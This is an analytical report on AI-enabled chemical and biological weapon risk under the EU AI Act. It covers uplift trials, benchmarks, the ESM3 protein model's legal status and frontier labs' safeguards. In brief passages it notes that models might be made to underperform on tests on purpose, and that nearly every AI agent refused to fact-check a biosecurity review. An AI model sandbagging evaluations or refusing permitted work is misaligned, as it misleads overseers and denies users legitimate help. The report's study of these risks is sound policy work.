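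The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, assesses an AI model alone rather than people using one. Researchers ask the model questions about practical laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of expert virologists. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model outperformed 94% of the experts, even in their own specialities. This is evidence of what the model knows, not of what a novice could do with it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes its own model's results, also distinguishes "risk-relevant virology knowledge" from the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

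AI companies have also run trials on planning an attack. Anthropic's 2025 trial with Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift trials were very small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

### Why good answers may not lead to finished experiments

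Part of the gap between written and laboratory results may be statistical. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 novices pass the knowledge step of a project without AI and 60 of 100 pass it with AI, but only one in ten of those who pass then completes the practical step, with or without AI. Two novices finish without AI and six with it. A written test of the knowledge step would show a large gain, but a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group might have one or two finishers without AI and four or five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

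Novices also get less out of a model than its test scores suggest. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment.

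It is unclear whether using a model more would have helped. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells. But AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because people may ask more questions when they are keen or when they are stuck.

Some laboratory work is also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

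### What the results mean for the Code's test

The Code covers help at any stage, from designing a weapon to using it, so the written results are relevant even if AI doesn't help more people complete the laboratory work. They suggest that the models of 2025 lowered the barrier to planning. They don't establish whether models lowered the barriers to an attack "significantly", because an attacker with a better plan may still fail at the same practical step.

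The Active Site trial comes closer to testing the whole task, but the range of its results is too wide for a provider to cite the trial convincingly as proof that its model adds no significant risk, or for the AI Office to cite it as proof of the opposite. It also provides little evidence about a model released in late 2026.

The AI Act requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, but none of these trials tests whether it is. They compared AI with the internet, so researchers would need to add a group using an older model to measure how much an advanced model adds.

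The Code also applies to models that help a skilled person do more damage, which trials with novices cannot measure. In a trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, plans by biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though reviewers considered none of the plans fully viable. Public evidence on what experts can do in a laboratory with AI is harder to find, which is a serious gap because experts face fewer practical obstacles.

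### What a benchmark can show a regulator

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It is much cheaper than a human trial, and a regulator can use it to test every provider's model on the same tasks. Vanschoren (2025) examines the limits of benchmarks in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside expert's study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study refers to the third draft of the Code and does not represent the Commission's position.

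Vanschoren distinguishes tests of general ability from safety benchmarks, which test for specific dangers. A safety benchmark can show that a model with mediocre general scores is dangerous in one subject, or that it complies with requests it should refuse. On one benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, many models failed more than 10% of the time.

A high benchmark score does not by itself mean a high risk, because the score does not measure how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they can get the materials or how well the provider's safeguards work. In the invented estimate for Alder, a benchmark could inform the figure for the model's added help, but not the number of attempts.

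Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. If a model already outperforms 94% of experts, a higher score for its successor is little guide to any extra danger. Vanschoren recommends considering updates every six months and also using other methods, such as adversarial testing by experts, because a fixed test can miss dangers that its designers didn't foresee. Regulators also need rules against gaming the tests, since a provider might tune a model to a test or make it underperform on purpose.

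To save money, Vanschoren proposes that all general-purpose models should first take a cheap test, mainly of general ability, and that only those that score above a threshold or are meant for high-risk fields should take the full CBRN tests. But the study also warns that a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. A model that scored poorly on general questions but well on biology might therefore skip the full tests.

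Some newer evaluations are designed to be closer to real laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete as much of a simulated laboratory project as it could, using harmless organisms. Unlike a set of separate questions, this tests whether a model can connect many steps. A simulation may still leave out the spills and broken equipment that can ruin a real experiment.

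### Chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse

The Code requires providers to assess all four kinds of CBRN risk, but the public evidence is very uneven across them. Vanschoren's short survey of CBRN benchmarks mentions only work on biological and chemical weapons. AISI tests models on both biology and chemistry, and found that they had overtaken experts with doctorates in each subject, though by a smaller margin in chemistry. These tests measure scientific knowledge, not how much a model would help someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

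The best-known chemical example involves a specialised tool, so it provides little evidence about general-purpose chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in Japanese, reports that AI for drug discovery, run in reverse, can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, because someone would have to make the chemical and find a way to use it.

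The shortage of studies probably has practical causes. Biologists can often replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one that needs similar handling, so a trial can be realistic and safe. Realistic nuclear exercises for volunteers are harder to design because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and governments control the materials. Those controls may also limit how much better advice increases the risk of nuclear misuse, since a chatbot cannot supply the materials. But the lack of published trials is not evidence that the risk is low.

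### How large is the risk?

People who think the risk is overstated can point to the Active Site trial, where participants with and without AI did far worse than experts had predicted, and AI did not produce the expected advantage. In a survey, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The trial also left out some difficulties of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project.

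There has also been no known catastrophe. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2026 that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists think present safeguards are enough. Some people also suspect the companies' motives. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the wider alarm about AI was accurate or a way to promote companies before they sold shares, and thought the truth was probably somewhere in between.

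One argument for precaution is that AI models change quickly. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and the reanalysis of the advice followed in November. By then the models in the trial were well out of date. A regulator that waited for a conclusive trial of each model would always be acting after newer models had replaced it. Another argument is that even a small probability of an attack can justify considerable effort to prevent it if the attack could kill thousands of people.

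In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) question whether inexperience does much to prevent misuse. They argue that "tacit knowledge", meaning skill that is hard to put into words, covers very different abilities. Someone can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, but the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

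The Active Site results give this argument mixed support. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, well above what the researchers had expected. But hardly anyone in either group completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, and most biology students have teachers, which those participants lacked.

Automation could make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the study does not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

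Some evidence also comes from real use. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary, identifies the users as scientists and calls the findings very worrying. Anthropic did not claim that the users meant harm. The cases are a reason to study trained people as well as novices, but they are not evidence of a weapons programme.

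In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen its resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

Precautions against misuse can hinder honest users. Turner (2026) asked AI agents to check the facts in the review he introduces in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and he eventually did the checking himself.

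The evidence supports precaution, but not the most alarming claims. Models clearly help novices with the written part of the work. The main reassuring result comes from an underpowered trial of older models, and newer models have partly corrected the advice those models gave. The trial still makes it unlikely that the models it tested made ordinary novices competent at producing viruses. The most useful next experiment would be a larger trial that uses 2026 models and includes people with some laboratory training.

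## ESM3: a biology model that appears to fall outside the rules

ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins. Biologists can use it to work on medicines and enzymes, but some researchers fear that models like it could help a skilled attacker make a disease more dangerous. The AI Act's duty to assess CBRN misuse probably does not cover ESM3, because it applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's interpretation of that term seems to exclude a model that works with proteins instead of human language.

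### How ESM3 works and who made it

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Their order, known as the sequence, largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3's developers turned sequence, shape and function into strings of symbols, hid some of them and trained the model to fill the gaps. A scientist can then supply part of a sequence, part of a shape or a keyword for a function, and the model generates a complete protein, which may be one that doesn't exist in nature.

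EvolutionaryScale, a start-up run by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3 in June 2024 together with more than $142 million in funding, as Fortune (2024) reported. In November 2025 the company became part of Biohub, the non-profit research organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Singh, writing for Reuters.

Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the model in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* by designing a protein that glows green, like those in jellyfish. Its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the nearest known fluorescent protein, a difference they estimate would take natural evolution more than 500 million years. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, the team tested 96 designs, found one that glowed dimly, and used it as the starting point for another 96, which included the bright protein.

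Hayes and colleagues trained ESM3 in three sizes and made the glowing protein with the middle one:

| Version | Parameters | Training operations | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | At most 2.7 × 10^21 | Anyone can download an open version |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | Through the developer's service |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Through the developer's service |

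As a precaution before releasing the open version, the developers removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data, targeting viruses and organisms on an American list of dangerous agents, and deleted 14% of the function keywords. The filtering made the model worse at predicting how mutations affect virus proteins. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for these proteins, but hardly changed for others, from 0.46 to 0.45. All the outside experts the developers consulted agreed that the benefits of release greatly outweighed the risks.

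### Why some researchers want the duty to apply

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) distinguishes two dangers. A chatbot might help more people succeed in a biological attack, while a model trained on biological data might make an attack, or a laboratory accident, far more devastating. The Code of Practice covers both, because its definition of CBRN risk includes increasing the impact malicious actors could achieve.

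Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues make the fullest legal argument about ESM3 in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (May 2026). They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

Small improvements at several steps can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the seven steps, and so about a 0.8% chance of completing them all. If a model raises the chance at four steps to 60%, the overall chance doubles to about 1.6%. But if one of the other steps, such as getting into a suitable laboratory, has a 1% chance instead of 50%, both overall chances fall fiftyfold, and the model doubles a much smaller chance.

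Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they did not measure ESM3's effect. They analyse the open version because it is the easiest for an attacker to obtain. That is sensible, but the virus data was removed from this version, so it may be less useful to an attacker than they suggest. They also cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. Their case for assessing ESM3 is therefore stronger than any case that it is dangerous.

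### Is a protein model "general-purpose"?

One of the conditions in Article 3(63) is that developers can build the model into many products. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 plainly meets it, because other software can use the model's predictions to rank, screen or improve proteins.

The other two conditions, "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, are harder to apply because the Act does not define generality. ESM3 can predict a protein's shape, suggest its function and design new sequences. A biologist would consider these different tasks, but they all concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether variety within one subject is enough.

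The recitals can be read as both for and against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, without human labelling of each example. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, and it was trained by filling in hidden symbols, which is a form of self-supervision. Recital 99, however, gives large generative models as the typical example and mentions text, audio, images and video. Qureshi and colleagues infer that legislators were thinking of models with a much broader range.

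### The Commission's criterion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) largely settle this ambiguity, and suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Under their rule of thumb, a general-purpose model must meet the threshold of 10^23 training operations and generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and considers that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

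Of the three ESM3 versions, only the large one meets the computing part of this test. Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly give the smallest version the large version's figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations. The smallest version's correct figure is at least 37 times lower than the Commission's threshold, so this version, which worries them most, would normally fall outside the guidelines even without the language requirement.

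Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that the Commission first proposed a lower computing threshold of 10^22 operations, which the medium ESM3 would have exceeded. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that its smaller example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

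Hopkins proposes two ways to bring the large ESM3 within the guidelines. One is to treat protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines never specify that the language must be human. The Commission does count computer code as text, which gives this reading a little support. But the Commission chose language because it has so many different uses, and a protein sequence cannot express a legal argument or a recipe. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines mean human language. They overstate the point slightly when they write that ESM3 receives no human-language input, because users can give it function keywords. Users choose those keywords from a fixed vocabulary, though, which is very different from holding a conversation.

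Hopkins's other proposal relies on the guidelines' exception for a model that fails the rule of thumb but "exceptionally" displays significant generality. This is the better argument, because the Commission wrote the exception for unusual models and promises to assess each case individually. The Commission would still have to accept that a wide range of protein tasks counts as significant generality. That is doubtful, because the guidelines list models that only transcribe speech, play chess or simulate weather and other "physical systems" as out of scope, even if their training used 10^24 operations.

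### Could the Commission designate ESM3?

ESM3 also falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, since the large version used about a ninth of that. But under Article 51(1)(b) the Commission can designate a model as equivalent to the most advanced ones, using the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is the type of input and output, with "biological sequences" as the example.

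Qureshi and colleagues take this example as evidence that legislators had biological risks in mind, which seems right. But it does not show that legislators considered a protein model general-purpose, because they could equally have been thinking of a chatbot that can also read and write genetic sequences.

The more serious obstacle is that the opening words of the European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* apply the criteria to "a general-purpose AI model". Hopkins agrees that the Commission cannot designate a model that is not general-purpose. The Commission would therefore have to find that ESM3 is general-purpose before it could consider the biological sequences.

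Even then, the Commission would have to decide which "most advanced models" to compare ESM3 with. ESM3 is far weaker than the leading chatbots at nearly everything except proteins. Comparing it with other protein models would make more sense for biological risk, but ESM3 dates from 2024, and under the guidelines the most advanced level changes as the technology advances. The Commission might have a better case for designating a newer biology model.

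If the Commission designated ESM3, the systemic-risk duties would begin when it informed the provider. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months, but would need new and objective reasons. According to the guidelines, a provider contesting the classification of a model with high-impact capabilities cannot rely on its safeguards, because the risk still exists and the provider must keep managing it. Biohub could reply that filtering the training data is different from adding a safeguard, because it reduces what the model can do.

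### What the law covers now, and what its critics want

Qureshi and colleagues want the systemic-risk duties to apply to ESM3, but conclude that the Act does not currently regulate it in any meaningful way. They describe designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would also like the Commission to revise its guidelines. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Commission could adopt a broader reading without new legislation. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the current interpretation, and a provider could reasonably complain if it changed that interpretation without warning.

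A more thorough remedy would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would address the cause of the gap, which is that the Act now requires a provider to assess CBRN risk only if its model is broad enough and close enough to the frontier. How dangerous the model is in one subject matters only after it meets those conditions. A chatbot with mediocre biology can therefore come under the duty because of its overall size, while a model far better at biology falls outside it because it can do nothing else.

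The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to either criticism. In May 2026, its page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the original July 2025 text. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the same computing threshold and a similar language criterion. The dates are probably mistakes and are not evidence of a new policy on biology models.

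Biohub's non-profit status also makes it uncertain whether the Act applies. The Act covers models that a provider supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and exempts some models developed only for scientific research. Just before Biohub took over, Hopkins argued that the large ESM3 was outside the research exemption because it had commercial uses. A charity giving models to scientists has a stronger case that its activity is not commercial. But Singh reports that Biohub's 2026 models will also be available through platforms such as Amazon's AWS Bio Discovery.

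### The case against extending the duty

Specialist tools probably help experts more than novices, which is one reason for caution. Someone who cannot grow cells will gain little from a list of promising protein sequences, and the few people who could use such a list already have other methods. Qureshi and colleagues reply that a chatbot could help a novice use the specialist model. This is plausible, but the published uplift trials provide little evidence on it. The objection is also weaker against Hopkins's concern, which is about how much damage a capable attacker could do.

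Other laws might control access more precisely. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has suggested that the US Congress pass narrow legislation on the most serious biological risks. Its ideas include standards for evaluating models, oversight of dangerous research done on computers, and restricted access to especially sensitive training data. Such rules would apply because of the hazard, regardless of whether a protein counts as a language.

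The EU has less to offer so far. Its export controls cover some biotechnology but do not list biological AI models, and they would not stop an attacker already in the EU. Qureshi and colleagues also mention the proposed European Biotech Act, which is at an early stage. These alternatives are reasons to think carefully before stretching the AI Act, but they do not fill the gap today.

Wider rules could also burden ordinary biological research. Scientists have used earlier ESM models to improve antibodies and predict the effects of mutations. BioNTech and InstaDeep retrained one on coronavirus proteins, and Biohub reports that the retrained model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A provider that removed all virus data to satisfy a regulator would make its model worse at this kind of work.

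The burden would depend on the remedy. If the Commission only dropped the language requirement, one of the first models affected might be ESMC 6B, a newer protein model that anyone can download. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* reports 2.37 × 10^23 training operations, just over the threshold for general-purpose models. Biohub would have to publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy, but as an open-source developer it could avoid much of the other paperwork. This seems manageable for an organisation of its size.

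Designation would be far more burdensome, because the provider would have to evaluate the model for systemic risk, protect it against theft and possibly stop offering downloads. Hopkins answers that only the most powerful models would face these duties, and that the research exemption would protect academic work. But Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the ESMC models match or outperform far larger ones from the previous generation, so the most capable biology models may not be the largest. The Commission would need tests of biological capability to choose the right ones. In the talk *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, Hopkins also urged policymakers to allow for the differences between biological models and chatbots. Those differences are a good reason not to apply the Code's procedures to both without changes.

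### If a chatbot uses ESM3

The result would be different if someone used ESM3 through a leading chatbot that could operate it as a tool. The model behind the chatbot is general-purpose, and the Code lists access to tools as a source of systemic risk. The chatbot's provider would therefore have to consider what its model could do with ESM3. ESM3's provider would still have no such duty when someone downloads ESM3 and uses it directly.

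## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: signatories that control access to their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop leading chatbots, which someone might use to operate a tool like ESM3. All three have signed the Code. They run their most capable models on their own computers, so they can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts.

Each company had a policy on CBRN misuse before the Code existed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like the Code's risk tiers, these policies tie specific safeguards to specific levels of capability. The Code therefore seems to have changed little at first in how the companies dealt with biological and chemical misuse. It may matter more by limiting how far they can relax their own rules.

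### The attackers each company has in mind

A system card is a document that a company publishes when it releases a model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The OpenAI thresholds below come from the April 2025 version of its framework, and the Google DeepMind thresholds come from the September 2025 version of its own framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares those two versions with the Code.

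| Threshold | Malicious user | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in producing or obtaining a known weapon and using it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Doing the specialist's job in developing a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
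| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Enabling the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Someone with low to medium resources | Help that adds to the expected harm on a severe scale |

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

These definitions leave a lot to judgement because they don't quantify "significant", "meaningful" or "severe". METR's example of a company's Framework is a little more precise and covers weapons that could kill more than 100 people. That figure measures only the harm, not how much a model must improve a novice's chances.

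OpenAI judges how much a model would help an attacker by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This fixed baseline avoids a problem with the AI Act, under which a risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. If each new model helps an attacker only slightly more than the last, a comparison with last year's model may never show a significant increase, while a comparison with 2021 would show the total increase.

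### Anthropic's stricter protections in May 2025

Anthropic first used its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for CBRN weapons, though it had not established that it had.

The protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check questions and answers for dangerous content. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic wanted to stop "the most pernicious" misuse while keeping Claude as useful as its rivals. He said it was not trying to block every misuse involving biological weapons that could kill people without causing a pandemic. Anthropic also removed users who repeatedly tried to get round the safeguards, and offered rewards to people who reported a method that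 defeated all the safeguards at once.

This target fits the Act's focus on large-scale harm, but it may be narrower than the Code's definition of CBRN risk, which refers to "attacks" and does not require a pandemic. An attack that killed a few hundred people could fall below Anthropic's 2025 target and still count as a systemic risk.

The stricter protections also covered theft of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had revised its policy and narrowed the range of insiders that this security standard was meant to stop. Anthropic called the revision a clarification based on a deeper understanding of the threats. The Code asks signatories to protect weights against insiders too, so meeting the narrower standard might not satisfy the Code.

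### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic took a much broader approach in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the block works. When a classifier detects a biology request in a restricted category, the system sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable could give a malicious user significant uplift. The company was also worried about governments, and cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

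METR had proposed a similar arrangement in its example. Customers would have to prove their identity to use a model's advanced chemistry and biology capabilities, and requests on those subjects from everyone else could go to a model below the dangerous tier.

An attacker whose request is rerouted rather than refused may still get an answer from the weaker model, Opus 5, but loses the extra help the stronger model could have given. This suits the Act's focus on risks specific to the most advanced models, but the arrangement's safety still depends partly on Opus 5's own safeguards.

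Anthropic kept the two forms in later versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity to apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, life scientists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Keeping records should help, because a filter that checks one question at a time can miss a pattern that emerges over a week.

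These checks resemble the EU's rules for sellers of explosives precursors and go further than the AI Act requires.

Checking customers does not prevent all misuse, since a trained scientist with a real employer can also intend harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports on cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which the company blocked scientists because their use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

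### Eleven months without the biology filters

Safeguards also fail in ordinary ways. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left its biology classifiers off for 11 months in a system used by contractors, affecting about 12 million exchanges a month. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of all its models, and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

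Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the risk was probably much lower than if the filters had failed for everyone. The number of exchanges also does not indicate how many concerned biology. But the episode exposes a weakness in any risk estimate that assumes the safeguards are running. In the invented example of Alder, the provider estimated that its safeguards stopped 90% of the model's added help. For users whose filters are off, that percentage is much lower, however well the filters performed in tests.

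Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the failure. An outsider could hardly have discovered it.

### How Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1

The Anthropic card for Mythos 5.1 is the most recent of the three companies' documents to describe in detail how a company places a model in a tier. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, but treated it as if it had. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

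The testers mostly used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. This is close to what the Code specifies. Even this version occasionally refused or performed poorly on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions.

Specialists in biology and chemistry worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. None gave it a 4, which meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

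In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to protect a crop from a fictional engineered disease. The two teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had one. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

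This is the most worrying result in the card, because CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists. But the exercise was about defence, and the teams only wrote plans. When a group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to plan an attack, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible.

The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22. Anthropic plans to drop a third automated test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically.

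Anthropic's case that the model falls short of CB-2 therefore relies mainly on the weaknesses reviewers noticed. The model rarely produced new ideas, gave overconfident plans and made mistakes only an expert would catch. These are good reasons to doubt that it can replace a leading specialist, but they come from a small number of people, and with only three chemists, one different opinion could change the overall assessment.

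Outside partners helped with several of these tests, but the card does not include an independent organisation's overall judgement on CB-2. It does include METR's findings on whether the model can automate AI research. Anthropic also uses external evaluators under its compliance framework, so the AI Office may have evidence that the public does not.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to have reached CB-2. He objects that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, and he wants it to specify what result would have crossed the threshold. In the test results he quotes, graders estimated that the work participants did in 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it. The estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

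His objection matters because the Code requires measurable tiers for CBRN. "Functionally replaces a world-leading specialist" clearly describes a serious danger, but two companies could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached it. The AI Office could more easily check a published rule, such as a minimum feasibility score from a panel of a stated size. But companies could also game such a rule more easily, and a model might become dangerous in a way the score didn't measure.

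### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI first applied its High safeguards on 17 July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary. It classified GPT-5 the same way in August.

OpenAI trained these models to refuse all help with weapons. They were supposed to withhold detailed practical instructions on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but could still give general explanations. A fast automated classifier also picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI could ban an account and, in extreme cases, contact the police.

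OpenAI also announced a special access programme through which vetted institutions working in fields such as biodefence could use a less restricted version. This is similar to Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos. The main difference is that OpenAI gives the general public a less detailed answer from the same model, while Anthropic gives them an answer from a weaker model.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model to be in place before release. Those for a Critical model must be in place during development, since a thief or an insider could misuse the model before it is released. OpenAI has continued to add tests, including the simulated laboratory project it gave to GPT-6.2 Astra.

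### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the capability level so that it can act before a model reaches that level. This works like the Code's safety margin. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released on 1 August 2025, reached the alert threshold for CBRN. The company took precautions and continued testing.

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the full CBRN level. The model's answers were accurate and occasionally practical, but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help the attackers Google DeepMind had considered.

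If a model does reach the level, the framework calls for a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body within the company must approve the safety case before the model's general release. The safeguards can include training the model to refuse, filtering and detecting misuse, and procedures for responding to it. A safety case is similar to a Model Report, except that the company's own managers decide whether it is convincing.

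### Where the policies fall short of the Code

The most obvious gap is in radiological and nuclear risks. In April 2025, OpenAI moved both out of the categories for which it tracks thresholds and into a group for further research. The CBRN thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 system card cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risks, and in August 2025 it announced a classifier that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

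There are reasons to give radiological and nuclear risks less attention. Governments control nuclear materials tightly, and METR left radiological weapons out of the CBRN tier in its example because it expected them to kill few people. But the Code does not let signatories omit either risk. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework includes both, and the other companies may cover them in documents that only the AI Office has seen.

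Google DeepMind's framework has a different gap, in its protection of model weights. For its CBRN level, it recommends security at about the second of RAND's five levels. The Code requires signatories to protect against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, which closely matches the attacker in RAND's third level. The framework therefore recommends less security than Google accepted when it signed the Code, though the company's actual security may well be better.

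OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The provision has some logic, because a safeguard achieves less if attackers can use another product. But it could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in turn, each citing the other's lapse. The Code has a comparable exemption for the security of weights, but extending it to a company's other safeguards would be hard to justify.

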